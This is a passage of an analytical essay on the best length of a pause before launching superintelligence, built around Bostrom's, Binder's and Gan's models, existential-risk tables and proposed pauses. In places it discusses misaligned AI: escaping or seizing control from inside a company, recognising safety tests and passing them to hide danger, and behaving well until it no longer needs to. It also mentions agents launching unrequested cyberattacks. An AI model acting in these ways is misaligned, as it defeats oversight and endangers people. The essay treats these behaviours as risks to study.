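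An AI could also do great harm before anyone launches it, by escaping from the company or seizing control from inside it. Bostrom's model instead puts all the risk of AI-caused extinction at the moment of launch. Alexander pointed out that on the classic view of alignment, which he associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI could endanger humanity even from a walled-off test environment.

A short pause can still be worthwhile if the danger comes from keeping the system. In the worked example, people should wait the full 1.3 years as long as keeping the system has less than about a 12% chance per year of killing everyone. The early research removes enough risk to outweigh even a large danger of this kind.

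If the danger comes from building the system, a pause afterwards is too late to prevent it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI kills everyone before the pause begins and, if everyone survives until then, a one-in-three chance that an immediate launch kills everyone. The total risk without a pause is 50%, as in the worked example, but the same 1.3-year pause lowers it to only 34% instead of 17%. Developers who expect this kind of danger should pause before they train the system, even if research on weaker models goes more slowly.

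## How the best length changes when future people count

The calculations so far give the best delay for people alive today. On the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, the best delay is much longer. It is still finite, because other dangers could destroy humanity during the delay.

### One percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that ten billion people could live around each of the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. About 10^23 people could then live there at once, and humanity would lose about a hundred trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settlement. If people lived as computer simulations powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives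 a second.

Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety before speed, though it looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, ten million years are 1% of it. He therefore concluded that lowering existential risk, the risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

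That figure is the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point, but research may achieve that cut far sooner. Suppose launch risk starts at 50%, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the only harm from waiting is that it uses up part of a billion-year future. The best delay is then about 170 years. By then the risk is around one in a hundred million, and the reduction from another year of research is worth less than the year it uses up.

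The argument also assumes that humanity will have a long future once the danger from AI has passed. *High risk, low reward*, a summary of a challenge to such astronomical estimates, points out that a high existential risk in every century makes humanity less likely to reach later centuries. If the risk stayed at 10% per century forever, humanity could expect to last only about a thousand more years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million. Such reductions have overwhelming value only if the risk falls sharply after a dangerous period, known as the time of perils.

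### Other dangers during the wait

Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity before anyone launches superintelligence. If such dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, each year of waiting reduces the expected future by a thousandth. That is a million times the loss from shortening a billion-year future by one year.

Binder's 2021 model balances this danger against safety progress. It assumes a constant yearly existential risk, h, from everything except AI. A successful launch ends that risk for good, and a failed launch kills everyone. The aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. With p again standing for the launch risk at time t, that chance is:

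S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p), where p = p0·e^(−rt)

Its derivative is:

S′(t) = e^(−ht) × [r·p − h(1 − p)]

The term r·p is the launch risk that research removes in a year. The term h(1 − p) is the yearly chance that some other danger destroys a humanity that would have survived the launch. At the best launch date the two are equal, which gives:

p = h/(h + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(h + r)/h]

The rule for people alive today has almost the same form. If nobody died after a successful launch, it would be p = m0/(m0 + r), with the yearly death rate m0 in place of h. On the impersonal view, the patient awaiting surgery is humanity, whose yearly chance of dying is perhaps 0.1% instead of 2.5%. Individual deaths still matter, but they are too small a part of the possible future to affect the best launch date.

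With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and an h of 0.1%, humanity should wait about 38 years to launch, until the risk has fallen to 0.94%. The best wait for people alive today is 9.4 years. Waiting 38 years instead of 9.4 raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 95%. It also shortens the average life of people alive today from 910 years to about 565, because at Bostrom's death rate 61% of them would die before the launch.

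The best delay depends on how dangerous the rest of the world is:

| Yearly existential risk from other sources | Launch when risk is at or below | Best delay | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95.4% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77.3% |

As long as some danger remains every year, never launching is the worst choice in this model, since humanity would eventually go extinct anyway.

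In the model, a successful launch removes every other existential risk. If it only lowers the yearly risk from h to h1, and the aim is to make humanity last as long as possible, the rule becomes p = (h − h1)/(h + r). The best pause is then about 44 years if a launch halves the other risks, compared with 38 if it eliminates them. If a launch would leave them unchanged, it would not help humanity survive, and the only reason to accept any launch risk would be to give the people who live after it better lives.

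### How dangerous is the rest of the world?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the existential risk that delaying superintelligence would add with the risk it would remove, using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and far lower for asteroids and other natural hazards. Together, these long-lasting dangers add up to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that launching superintelligence in 2022 would carry a 50% risk and that a year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times the yearly risk from the long-lasting dangers. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without much added risk.

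New technologies are a larger worry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers people may create this century total about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, not far from the 0.1% in the example. But the danger may come mainly from one new technology, such as self-replicating machines. In that case, a delay does harm only if the technology arrives before superintelligence could help people control it.

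McAleese concluded that if alignment research has diminishing returns, the risk it removes each year will eventually drop below the risk from other new technologies. But in his rough estimate, research removes a constant one percentage point of risk a year until the risk reaches zero after fifty years. With other dangers at 0.08% a year, the best choice under that estimate is to wait the full fifty years. The yearly reduction drops below the other risks earlier only if returns diminish, which he assumes at the end, and when this happens depends on how quickly they diminish.

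Experts disagree widely about these other dangers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science is worth having if it also helps terrorists design viruses. He drew on a tournament in which 170 people discussed and forecast existential risks. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting near-term events. He estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

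A disagreement that large moves the best delay in the example from 38 years, if h is 0.1%, to about 85 years, if h is 140 times lower. Waiting too long is the worse mistake. Launching after 38 years reduces humanity's chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points if h is actually the lower value, while waiting 85 years reduces it by 3.5 points if h is actually 0.1%. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, which favors the longer delay, although his figures cover only the dangers of biotechnology.

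Scott Alexander describes the same trade-off in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which introduces the AI Futures Project's plan for a slower path to superintelligence. He lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling fertility and failing political systems among the problems AI could help solve. He worries much less about them than about dangerous AI arriving within five years. But as a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the other risks grow, until they "meet in the middle". He thinks this justifies a delay of decades but not centuries.

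Alexander gives no figures for this, and his image is slightly misleading. People should stop waiting when another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk that year adds from everything else. At that point, the risk from launching AI can still be larger than the yearly risk from everything else. In the 38-year example, the launch risk at the best date is 0.94%, about nine times that yearly risk.

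He also suggests that trustworthy AI at the level of top human experts could guard against nuclear war and probably cure aging before anyone builds superintelligence. If so, its launch could wait until 2100. Death rates and other existential risks would be lower by then, so both moral views would support a much longer delay.

Governments could also lower the other risks directly. McAleese recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Governments could, for example, restrict research on dangerous viruses and fund better vaccines. Each halving of h adds about 6.6 years to the best delay, because waiting for safer AI then carries less risk of something else going wrong.

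Some writers have used the same considerations to argue for faster AI development. *Differential technological development*, a preliminary essay, applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's overall exposure to the most extreme risks. This is weak evidence today because the participants gave their estimates long before modern AI systems existed.

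If selfish actors would accept higher risks, as Binder warns, publishing a safety technique could do harm. A government that fears a nuclear attack might face a 1% yearly chance of destruction and be willing to launch advanced AI at a risk of almost 9%. Suppose a careful developer has a technique that lowers its own launch risk to 8%, and plans to keep working until the risk is 1%. If it shares the technique, the government's risk also falls to 8%, and the government launches at once.

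### The short pause on both views

A short pause when AGI becomes available does well on both views, because research is fastest at the start. The next table applies both views to the staged pause example, in which research slows to 10% a year after 1.3 years and to 2% a year after 6.3 years. It again uses Bostrom's death rate and an existential risk of 0.1% a year from other sources.

| Length of pause | Launch risk | Chance that humanity survives | Average years of life for people alive today |
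|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 700 |
| 0.3 years | 34.8% | 65.1% | 906 |
| 1.3 years | 17.4% | 82.5% | 1,120 |
| 6.3 years | 10.3% | 89.1% | 1,079 |
| 20 years | 7.8% | 90.4% | 799 |
| 45 years | 4.7% | 91.1% | 461 |

The best pause for people alive today is 1.3 years, while the best pause for humanity's survival is about 45 years. But the shorter pause provides 79% of the improvement in humanity's chances of survival that the longer one does. People who disagree completely about the value of future lives can therefore agree that launching immediately would be a serious mistake. The longer pause is much harder to agree on, because people alive today would live shorter lives on average than with an immediate launch.

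The 79% figure overstates how good the short pause is on the impersonal view. The remaining 21% is 8.6 percentage points of extinction risk, or about a one-in-twelve chance of losing the whole future. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, avoiding that risk would justify a delay of more than 80 million years. Someone who holds the impersonal view should welcome the short pause as a first step and keep arguing for a longer one.

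The two best lengths move closer together if late research achieves very little. If research stopped after 6.3 years, further waiting would only expose humanity to other dangers, so the impersonal view would also favor launching then. The same is true if late research removes less than about 0.9% of the remaining risk per year. At the example's 2%, waiting past 6.3 years is worthwhile unless the other existential risks exceed about 0.23% a year, more than twice the figure in the table.

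Correcting the death rate also narrows the gap, because it lengthens the best pause for people alive today to 6.3 years. That pause provides 95% of the possible improvement in humanity's chances.

Most people probably care about both their own lives and humanity's future. One way to weigh the two is to ask how many years of life expectancy a person would give up to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. At Bostrom's death rate, anyone who would give up more than about 1.2 years should want a pause longer than 1.3 years. For someone who would give up 13 years, just over 1% of the average life they could expect, the best pause is 6.3 years. Research slows so much at that stage that the best pause stays at 6.3 years until the person would give up about 200 years. A pause of about six years therefore suits people who weigh the two very differently, but only if research slows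 when the example assumes it does.

### What people care about besides their own lives

Häggström objects that when Bostrom allows for people's concern for others, he considers only others who are already alive. The calculation therefore leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations. It also leaves out parents' hopes for grandchildren, because the only harm it counts from extinction is the deaths of people now living.

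In the comments on the forum version, Jan Kulveit made the related point that ordinary people want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but replied that AI could help them understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had "lamely" set aside. The calculation therefore omits one of the main reasons an ordinary person might refuse the gamble.

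Häggström doubts that many people would accept anything like the risks in the paper. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question absurd, and not to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He is guessing, not citing a survey, and finding the question absurd doesn't show that someone would refuse every risk. But the paper provides no evidence that people would accept such risks. Someone could reply that people misjudge their own interests and would want an early launch if they thought it through. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that could kill everyone for the sake of longer lives.

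How much people care about humanity's long-term future is partly an empirical question. One commenter cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people, when asked in a simple way, do not see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. More people did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Bostrom argued that governments also act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. They spend far more on current services than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to later generations.

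This evidence shows that people give future generations less weight than their own, but the person-affecting calculation gives no weight at all to people who might never exist. A critic on the forum imagined a case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives a happy life. Nobody now alive loses any years of life, so the calculation counts no harm. The critic argued that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. The figures for mixed views show that even a modest concern for humanity's survival can lengthen the best pause.

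The same critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose people in 1900 could have taken a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,400 more years of life and a 90% chance of extinction. They would have gained 140 years on average, far more than they could otherwise expect, but probably nobody alive today would have been born. A defender of the person-affecting view can consistently answer that people who are never born suffer no harm, but many people will see that answer as a reason to doubt the view.

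### Killing some people or risking everyone

Another commenter compared two ways of launching superintelligence. In the first, there is a 17% chance that everyone dies. In the second, 17% of people, about 1.4 billion, are chosen at random and die, and the rest live for centuries. The commenter's figure was 97%, replaced here with 17% because that is roughly the risk that remains after the best pause in the staged example. Each person's chance of survival is the same in both cases, so they count as equally good in the calculation. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second, since the survivors could have children and rebuild. Yet most people would consider it monstrous to kill 1.4 billion people so that the rest could live longer. The commenter concluded that the first option must be at least as bad.

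Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same. He added that the second option produces extreme inequality between those who die and those who live for centuries, which some people consider bad in itself.

The reply about inequality is a reason to think the second option might be worse. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less convincing, because a developer that launches a system with a 17% chance of killing everyone is also taking an action. People do accept some risks to others, such as when they build roads knowing that some drivers will die. But road users mostly choose to travel, and road accidents can't kill the whole species.

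### Consent

Häggström finds it shocking that the paper does not discuss consent. He argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that nobody should take such a gamble on humanity's behalf without asking permission. A calculation of average life expectancy cannot replace that permission, just as a surgeon who knows an operation would add ten years to a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

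Asking everyone would not remove the conflict, however. If a majority voted to wait forty years, many old and sick people who wanted an earlier launch would die without having agreed to the delay. Disease would cause those deaths, whereas a failed launch would itself kill people who might have lived for decades, but the majority would still have decided the fate of a minority.

Bostrom thinks legitimate procedures probably won't decide the outcome. He told Kulveit that the main question may be how people with a stake in it might want to influence events at the margin. He may be right, but a developer that relied on the calculation to launch without asking would help make the process illegitimate.

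He also defended studying a moral view that he does not fully accept. Philosophers often work out the consequences of one theory at a time, and he did the same in his 2003 paper for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments decide. The person-affecting view has serious defenders, who think that helping people who exist matters more than creating new ones. His critics reply that in the 2026 paper he often states conclusions without saying that they depend on this view. For example, he calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence without adding that this holds only for those who set future generations aside. The critics are right about this, because the choice of moral view can change the best delay from about nine years to about 38, even if every estimate of AI risk stays the same.

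### Outcomes worse than extinction

Several commenters worried about a launch that leaves people alive but miserable, for example because whoever controls the AI holds everyone else in permanent servitude. Binder leaves such outcomes out to keep his model simple, and Bostrom's calculation treats death as the worst result of a failed launch.

Counting outcomes worse than extinction lengthens the best delay, both for people alive today and on the impersonal view, which also counts future people. Suppose a failed launch is as bad as a successful one is good, and research lowers the risk of failure as quickly as before. On both views, the risk at which it is best to launch then halves. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 16 years for people alive today, and from 38 to 44 years on the impersonal view. The best delay might not lengthen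 if research aims only at preventing extinction, since an AI that reliably obeys its owners could make servitude more likely.

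## If safety progress starts slowly or its speed is unknown

In most of the examples so far, research starts lowering the risk on the first day of a delay. But researchers might work for years on ideas that make no system safer, and then succeed quickly. Suppose launch risk stays at 80% for ten years and then halves every year. With Bostrom's death rates and no discounting, the averages for people alive today are:

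| Delay | Launch risk | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 280 |
| 1 year | 80% | 274 |
| 5 years | 80% | 252 |
| 10 years | 80% | 227 |
| 11 years | 40% | 648 |
| 12 years | 20% | 840 |
| 14.6 years | 3.4% | 952 |
| 20 years | 0.1% | 864 |

A five-year pause is worse than none, because about 12% of people die while they wait and the launch is no safer for the rest. Any delay shorter than about ten years and one month is also worse than no delay.

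The stopping rule, which compares the gain and loss from waiting a little longer, fails here. Research removes no risk in the first year, so the deaths in that year outweigh the gain from waiting, and the rule favors launching at once. The rule worked with steady progress because average life peaked at only one length of delay, but here it peaks at two: no delay and, much higher, a delay of 14.6 years. Finding the higher peak requires comparing the total effects of different delays, because the first ten years of waiting shorten average life by 53 years and the eleventh adds 421 years.

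With the more realistic, rising death rate, an early pause is less harmful, but the pattern is the same. A five-year pause then gives an average of 274 years, still slightly worse than launching at once, and the best delay is about 15.5 years.

Waiting through an even longer period without safety progress could be worthwhile. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting is better than an immediate launch as long as the risk starts to fall within about 63 years. But a company with a two-year lead would do best not to pause, unless its pause gave governments time to arrange a longer one.

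Gan also gets an all-or-nothing result, but for a different reason. In his model, the danger of waiting falls as researchers learn, so if the first month of a pause is worthwhile, the later months are too. The best pause from a given date is therefore either no pause or one that uses up the company's whole lead.

### Why new science might be needed

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a long wait before research pays off. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book, they write that the alignment problem looks solvable in principle but that people are nowhere close to solving it. They also think today's researchers can't yet tell a real solution from one that only seems to work, and compare them to alchemists who were sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when an experiment fails, but a failed launch of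 superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in an earlier essay, *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities*. He worried that human scientists would have to solve alignment on the first critical try, before anyone had found the simple methods that work reliably, though he didn't claim they would find it impossible if they had a hundred years. Neural network researchers took decades to discover and adopt one simple improvement. Most networks used a mathematical function called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A much simpler function, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. An observer during those decades would have seen little sign that an easy improvement was available.

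Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to make people smarter. They hope that researchers somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. They are very unsure that the plan would work, but biotechnology researchers have told them there are promising ways to start. Enhanced researchers would still need years or decades to solve alignment, and any who were enhanced as embryos would first have to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the plan can succeed only if AI development stops first.

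If someone puts the launch risk near 100%, a long period without safety progress is hardly a reason to launch sooner. Suppose the risk stays at 99% for thirty years and then halves every year. Launching immediately gives people an average of 14 more years of life, less than the 40 they can expect without superintelligence. Waiting about 35 years gives them an average of 589. The stopping rule also works here, because at a 99% risk even never launching is better than launching now.

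One argument for such a slow start, made in the book's online material, is that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress on understanding intelligence and how to craft it. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critique of the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares still reason within their own approach instead of the one that mainstream AI researchers use. The seventy years are also weak evidence about the next ten, because for most of that time very few people worked on alignment and they had no capable systems to study.

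The more important disagreement is whether present methods will fail. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to the evolution of human appetites. The tastes that led our ancestors to healthy meals on the savannah lead people to Oreos now that factories make them. Similarly, an AI that seems friendly in training may stop being friendly once it can invent new options for itself.

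*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that AI systems may well keep following instructions in very unfamiliar situations, even with today's ordinary training. It argues that a similar comparison between AI failures and birth control is weak, because people who can use contraception still want children. If this reply is right, the launch risk starts far below 99%, and how soon research produces results matters much less. But the paper claims only that a good outcome is plausible, and a mistake could kill everyone.

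### Could AI do the missing research?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project shares some of this pessimism. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years if they were aligned. In that case the risk would fall slowly until such systems existed and quickly afterwards, which is a reason to save most of the delay until they exist.

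"A few years" allows for delays that faster thinking can't remove. Kokotajlo expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess their methods and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures may also lengthen each training run.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers couldn't train it specifically for alignment research, because they have no known correct answers to train it on. They also couldn't check whether its proposals were safe.

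The useful period might also be short. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that AI has often spent little or no time at the level of top human experts before far surpassing them. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

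The speed of progress in Go is not a strong objection to a planned pause, since developers could stop scaling while their systems were still at a useful level. They could also increase capability in small steps, using each trusted model to help check a slightly more capable one. However, this approach depends on the first model being trustworthy, and an error that one model misses could carry over to all its successors.

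The objection about checking is harder to answer. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it, but no such procedure exists for a claim that a superintelligent system will stay safe. Researchers can test a proposed method on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but a method that works on those models could still miss a more capable system that hides its aims. Kokotajlo himself warns that a misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer needs to.

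The disagreement is largely about how much safety research people can check without being able to do it themselves. AI could end the slow period within a few years if people can check most of the research. But if they can't check the hardest part, a large AI workforce might produce many convincing proposals without lowering the risk.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

Nobody knows when a safety breakthrough would come, whether from AI or from people. Suppose the risk stays at 80% until one arrives and then halves every year, and that the chance of a breakthrough is the same each year. For people alive today, waiting is better than launching immediately if that chance is above about 0.64% a year.

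This threshold of 0.64% a year is surprisingly low. At that rate, the average wait is about 155 years, and only a fifth of people now alive would live to see the breakthrough. But those who did could expect another 1,211 years of life on average, while an immediate launch gives everyone an average of 280. With a launch risk of 20% instead of 80%, waiting would be justified only if the yearly chance of a breakthrough were above about 18%.

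No one could fix the length of such a wait in advance. If the yearly chance of progress and the death rate stayed the same, the case for waiting would be as strong after twenty fruitless years as on the first day, so a pause could go on indefinitely even if everyone calculated correctly. In practice, twenty years without progress would be evidence that the chance was lower than people had thought, which might be a reason to stop waiting.

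### Testing the system during a pause

Bostrom also models developers who know how fast research will progress but not how dangerous their system is at the start. They think the risk of launching AGI as soon as it becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research then lowers the risk through the four stages described earlier, by the same fraction whatever the starting level.

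Each time research has cut the risk by another 20%, the developers run a test. The system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 64% risk fails 64% of the time. The developers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each level, they multiply its probability before the test by the chance that a system at that level would produce the result they saw. They then divide by the total for all seven levels to get the new probability.

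By the first test, for example, a starting risk of 80% has fallen to 64%, so a system at that level has a 36% chance of passing. Multiplying this by the prior probability of one in seven gives 5.1%. The average chance of passing across all seven levels is 60%, so after a pass the probability of this level is 5.1/60, or 8.6%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

| Risk when AGI becomes available | Risk at the first test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
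|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

Before the test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%.

The developers then decide about every 18 days whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom finds the best choice at each point by working backwards from the end of the period, which accounts for what later tests might reveal. In most cases the best policy is a short delay. The launch typically comes within a year or two unless the starting risk is high, in which case the system tends to keep failing tests and the wait is longer.

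A simplified version shows why testing helps. It uses only the first two tests, which come about two and seven months into the pause, and leaves out discounting and risk aversion. Research removes 10% of the risk per year in the moderate stage.

| What developers know | Length of pause | Average risk at launch | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test results | 4.5 years | 18.6% | 1,022 |
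| Results of two tests | 1.3 years after two passes, otherwise 6.3 | 17.6% | 1,058 |
| The exact starting risk | None to 6.3 years | 16.9% | 1,080 |

The system passes both tests about 49% of the time. With testing, the average pause is 3.9 years instead of a fixed 4.5, and the launch is also safer on average. The two crude tests provide about three-fifths of the benefit of knowing the starting risk exactly. They help because 4.5 years is too long for a system that passes both tests and too short for one that fails either. Bostrom's full model also gives better results with tests than with the best fixed pause, sometimes because the wait is shorter and sometimes because the launch is safer.

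The tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at measuring moderate risks. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. Starting from even odds, developers would need 25 passes in a row to be 95% sure that the risk was 10% rather than 20%. On this schedule, they would run only five tests in the first six years, and the sixth would come after about 14 years.

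The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't hide that it is dangerous. If such a system recognized half the tests it would otherwise fail and passed them, a pass would lower the average risk from 40% to only 34%, but developers who didn't know this would think the risk was 24%. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment, so real tests are probably less informative than the model's.

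These tests also wouldn't reveal a slow start. Developers run a test only after research has lowered the risk by another 20%, so they would run none during the ten unproductive years in the first example. They would need separate evidence to tell whether research was working.

### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

Gan compares rules that set a timetable with rules that limit the danger. A fixed pause lasts the same time however well safety research goes, so the risk that results is uncertain. If the rule instead limits monthly danger, the length of the delay is uncertain. In his example, keeping to the limit delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as he estimates, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

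A government therefore can't safely promise both a limit on danger and a 12-month limit on delay unless it knows something about how productive research is. In the example, no policy can meet both limits if productivity is below 57% of the estimate. If it is above 69%, a company can meet both by putting all its computing power into safety for a year before resuming development. Gan leaves open whether both limits can be met between 57% and 69%.

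An adjustable rule can still do worse than a fixed one. Gan tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. A 12-month pause near the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowered the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. The adjustable rule, a limit on danger, had effects ranging from a 74-point reduction in that probability to a 24-point increase. Such a limit may slow development only when the models are already dangerous, and by then less development remains for new safety knowledge to protect. A sensible compromise is an early pause with a fixed minimum length, which a government extends if the evidence is unfavorable.

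*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general case for adjustable rules. People can learn about a technology by using it more widely, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. In the paper's model, a company gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, and the company may know more than the regulator.

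The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date if it were in charge, and makes that the company's upper limit. It revises the limit as it learns more. The company may go slower, and since it is more willing to take risks than society is, any bad news that makes it hold back is also a good reason for society to do so. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

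The proof also covers cases where waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer. But it doesn't show how high the limit should be, and the guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information. If dangerous systems pass the regulator's tests, it will raise the limit when it should lower it.

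## Proposed pauses, from weeks to decades

Proposed pauses in AI development range from two weeks to a halt that could last decades. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes one of the shortest, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis, et al., 2025), proposes one of the longest.

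| Proposal | What starts the pause | How long it lasts | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | The letter's publication | At least six months, once | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Time passes |
| Amodei's waiting period | Each much stronger model | 60 to 90 days, repeated | A government agency | Time passes, unless the agency extends it |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company's decision | 2 to 9 months, once | The company itself | Competitors catch up |
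| Greenblatt's Plan B | A US government decision | 1 to 3 years, once | The US government | The country's lead runs out |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI reaches the level of top experts | About 5 years, within a 10-year delay | The United States and China | Confidence that AI is aligned |
| MIRI agreement | The agreement takes effect | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | Leaders judge that superintelligence can be built safely |

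The last two have no fixed end date, although *AI 2040* describes a world in which the work is finished by about 2040.

### Waits of two weeks to three months

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also has new reasons to worry, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

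Other people in the industry had already asked for ways to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These were requests to make a slowdown possible, so they don't imply a view on how long one should last.

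Amodei's November proposal is more specific. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. In the meantime, the company could keep doing research with its older models. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

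Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which ends automatically, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and will postpone it further if its safety and security work falls short.

These measures would slow AI down by much less than a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because companies would continue their research with models only slightly behind the newest ones. If the delay increases linearly with the length of the wait, these estimates imply that companies would have to wait about six months after each model to delay superintelligence by a year.

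Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates aren't independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling. Lifland also estimates that postponing Anthropic's training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

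That postponement may still have been useful. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Lifland is right, almost all the benefit came from this work rather than from the later arrival of dangerous models.

A short delay needs to lower the risk only slightly to be worthwhile for people alive today. Suppose the launch risk is 50%. At Bostrom's death rate, a delay of 126 days makes up for the deaths during that time if it lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. With the more realistic death rate used earlier, a reduction of about 0.1 points is enough. Someone who wants a ten-year pause therefore also has good reason to support a 60-day wait, unless the wait makes a longer pause less likely.

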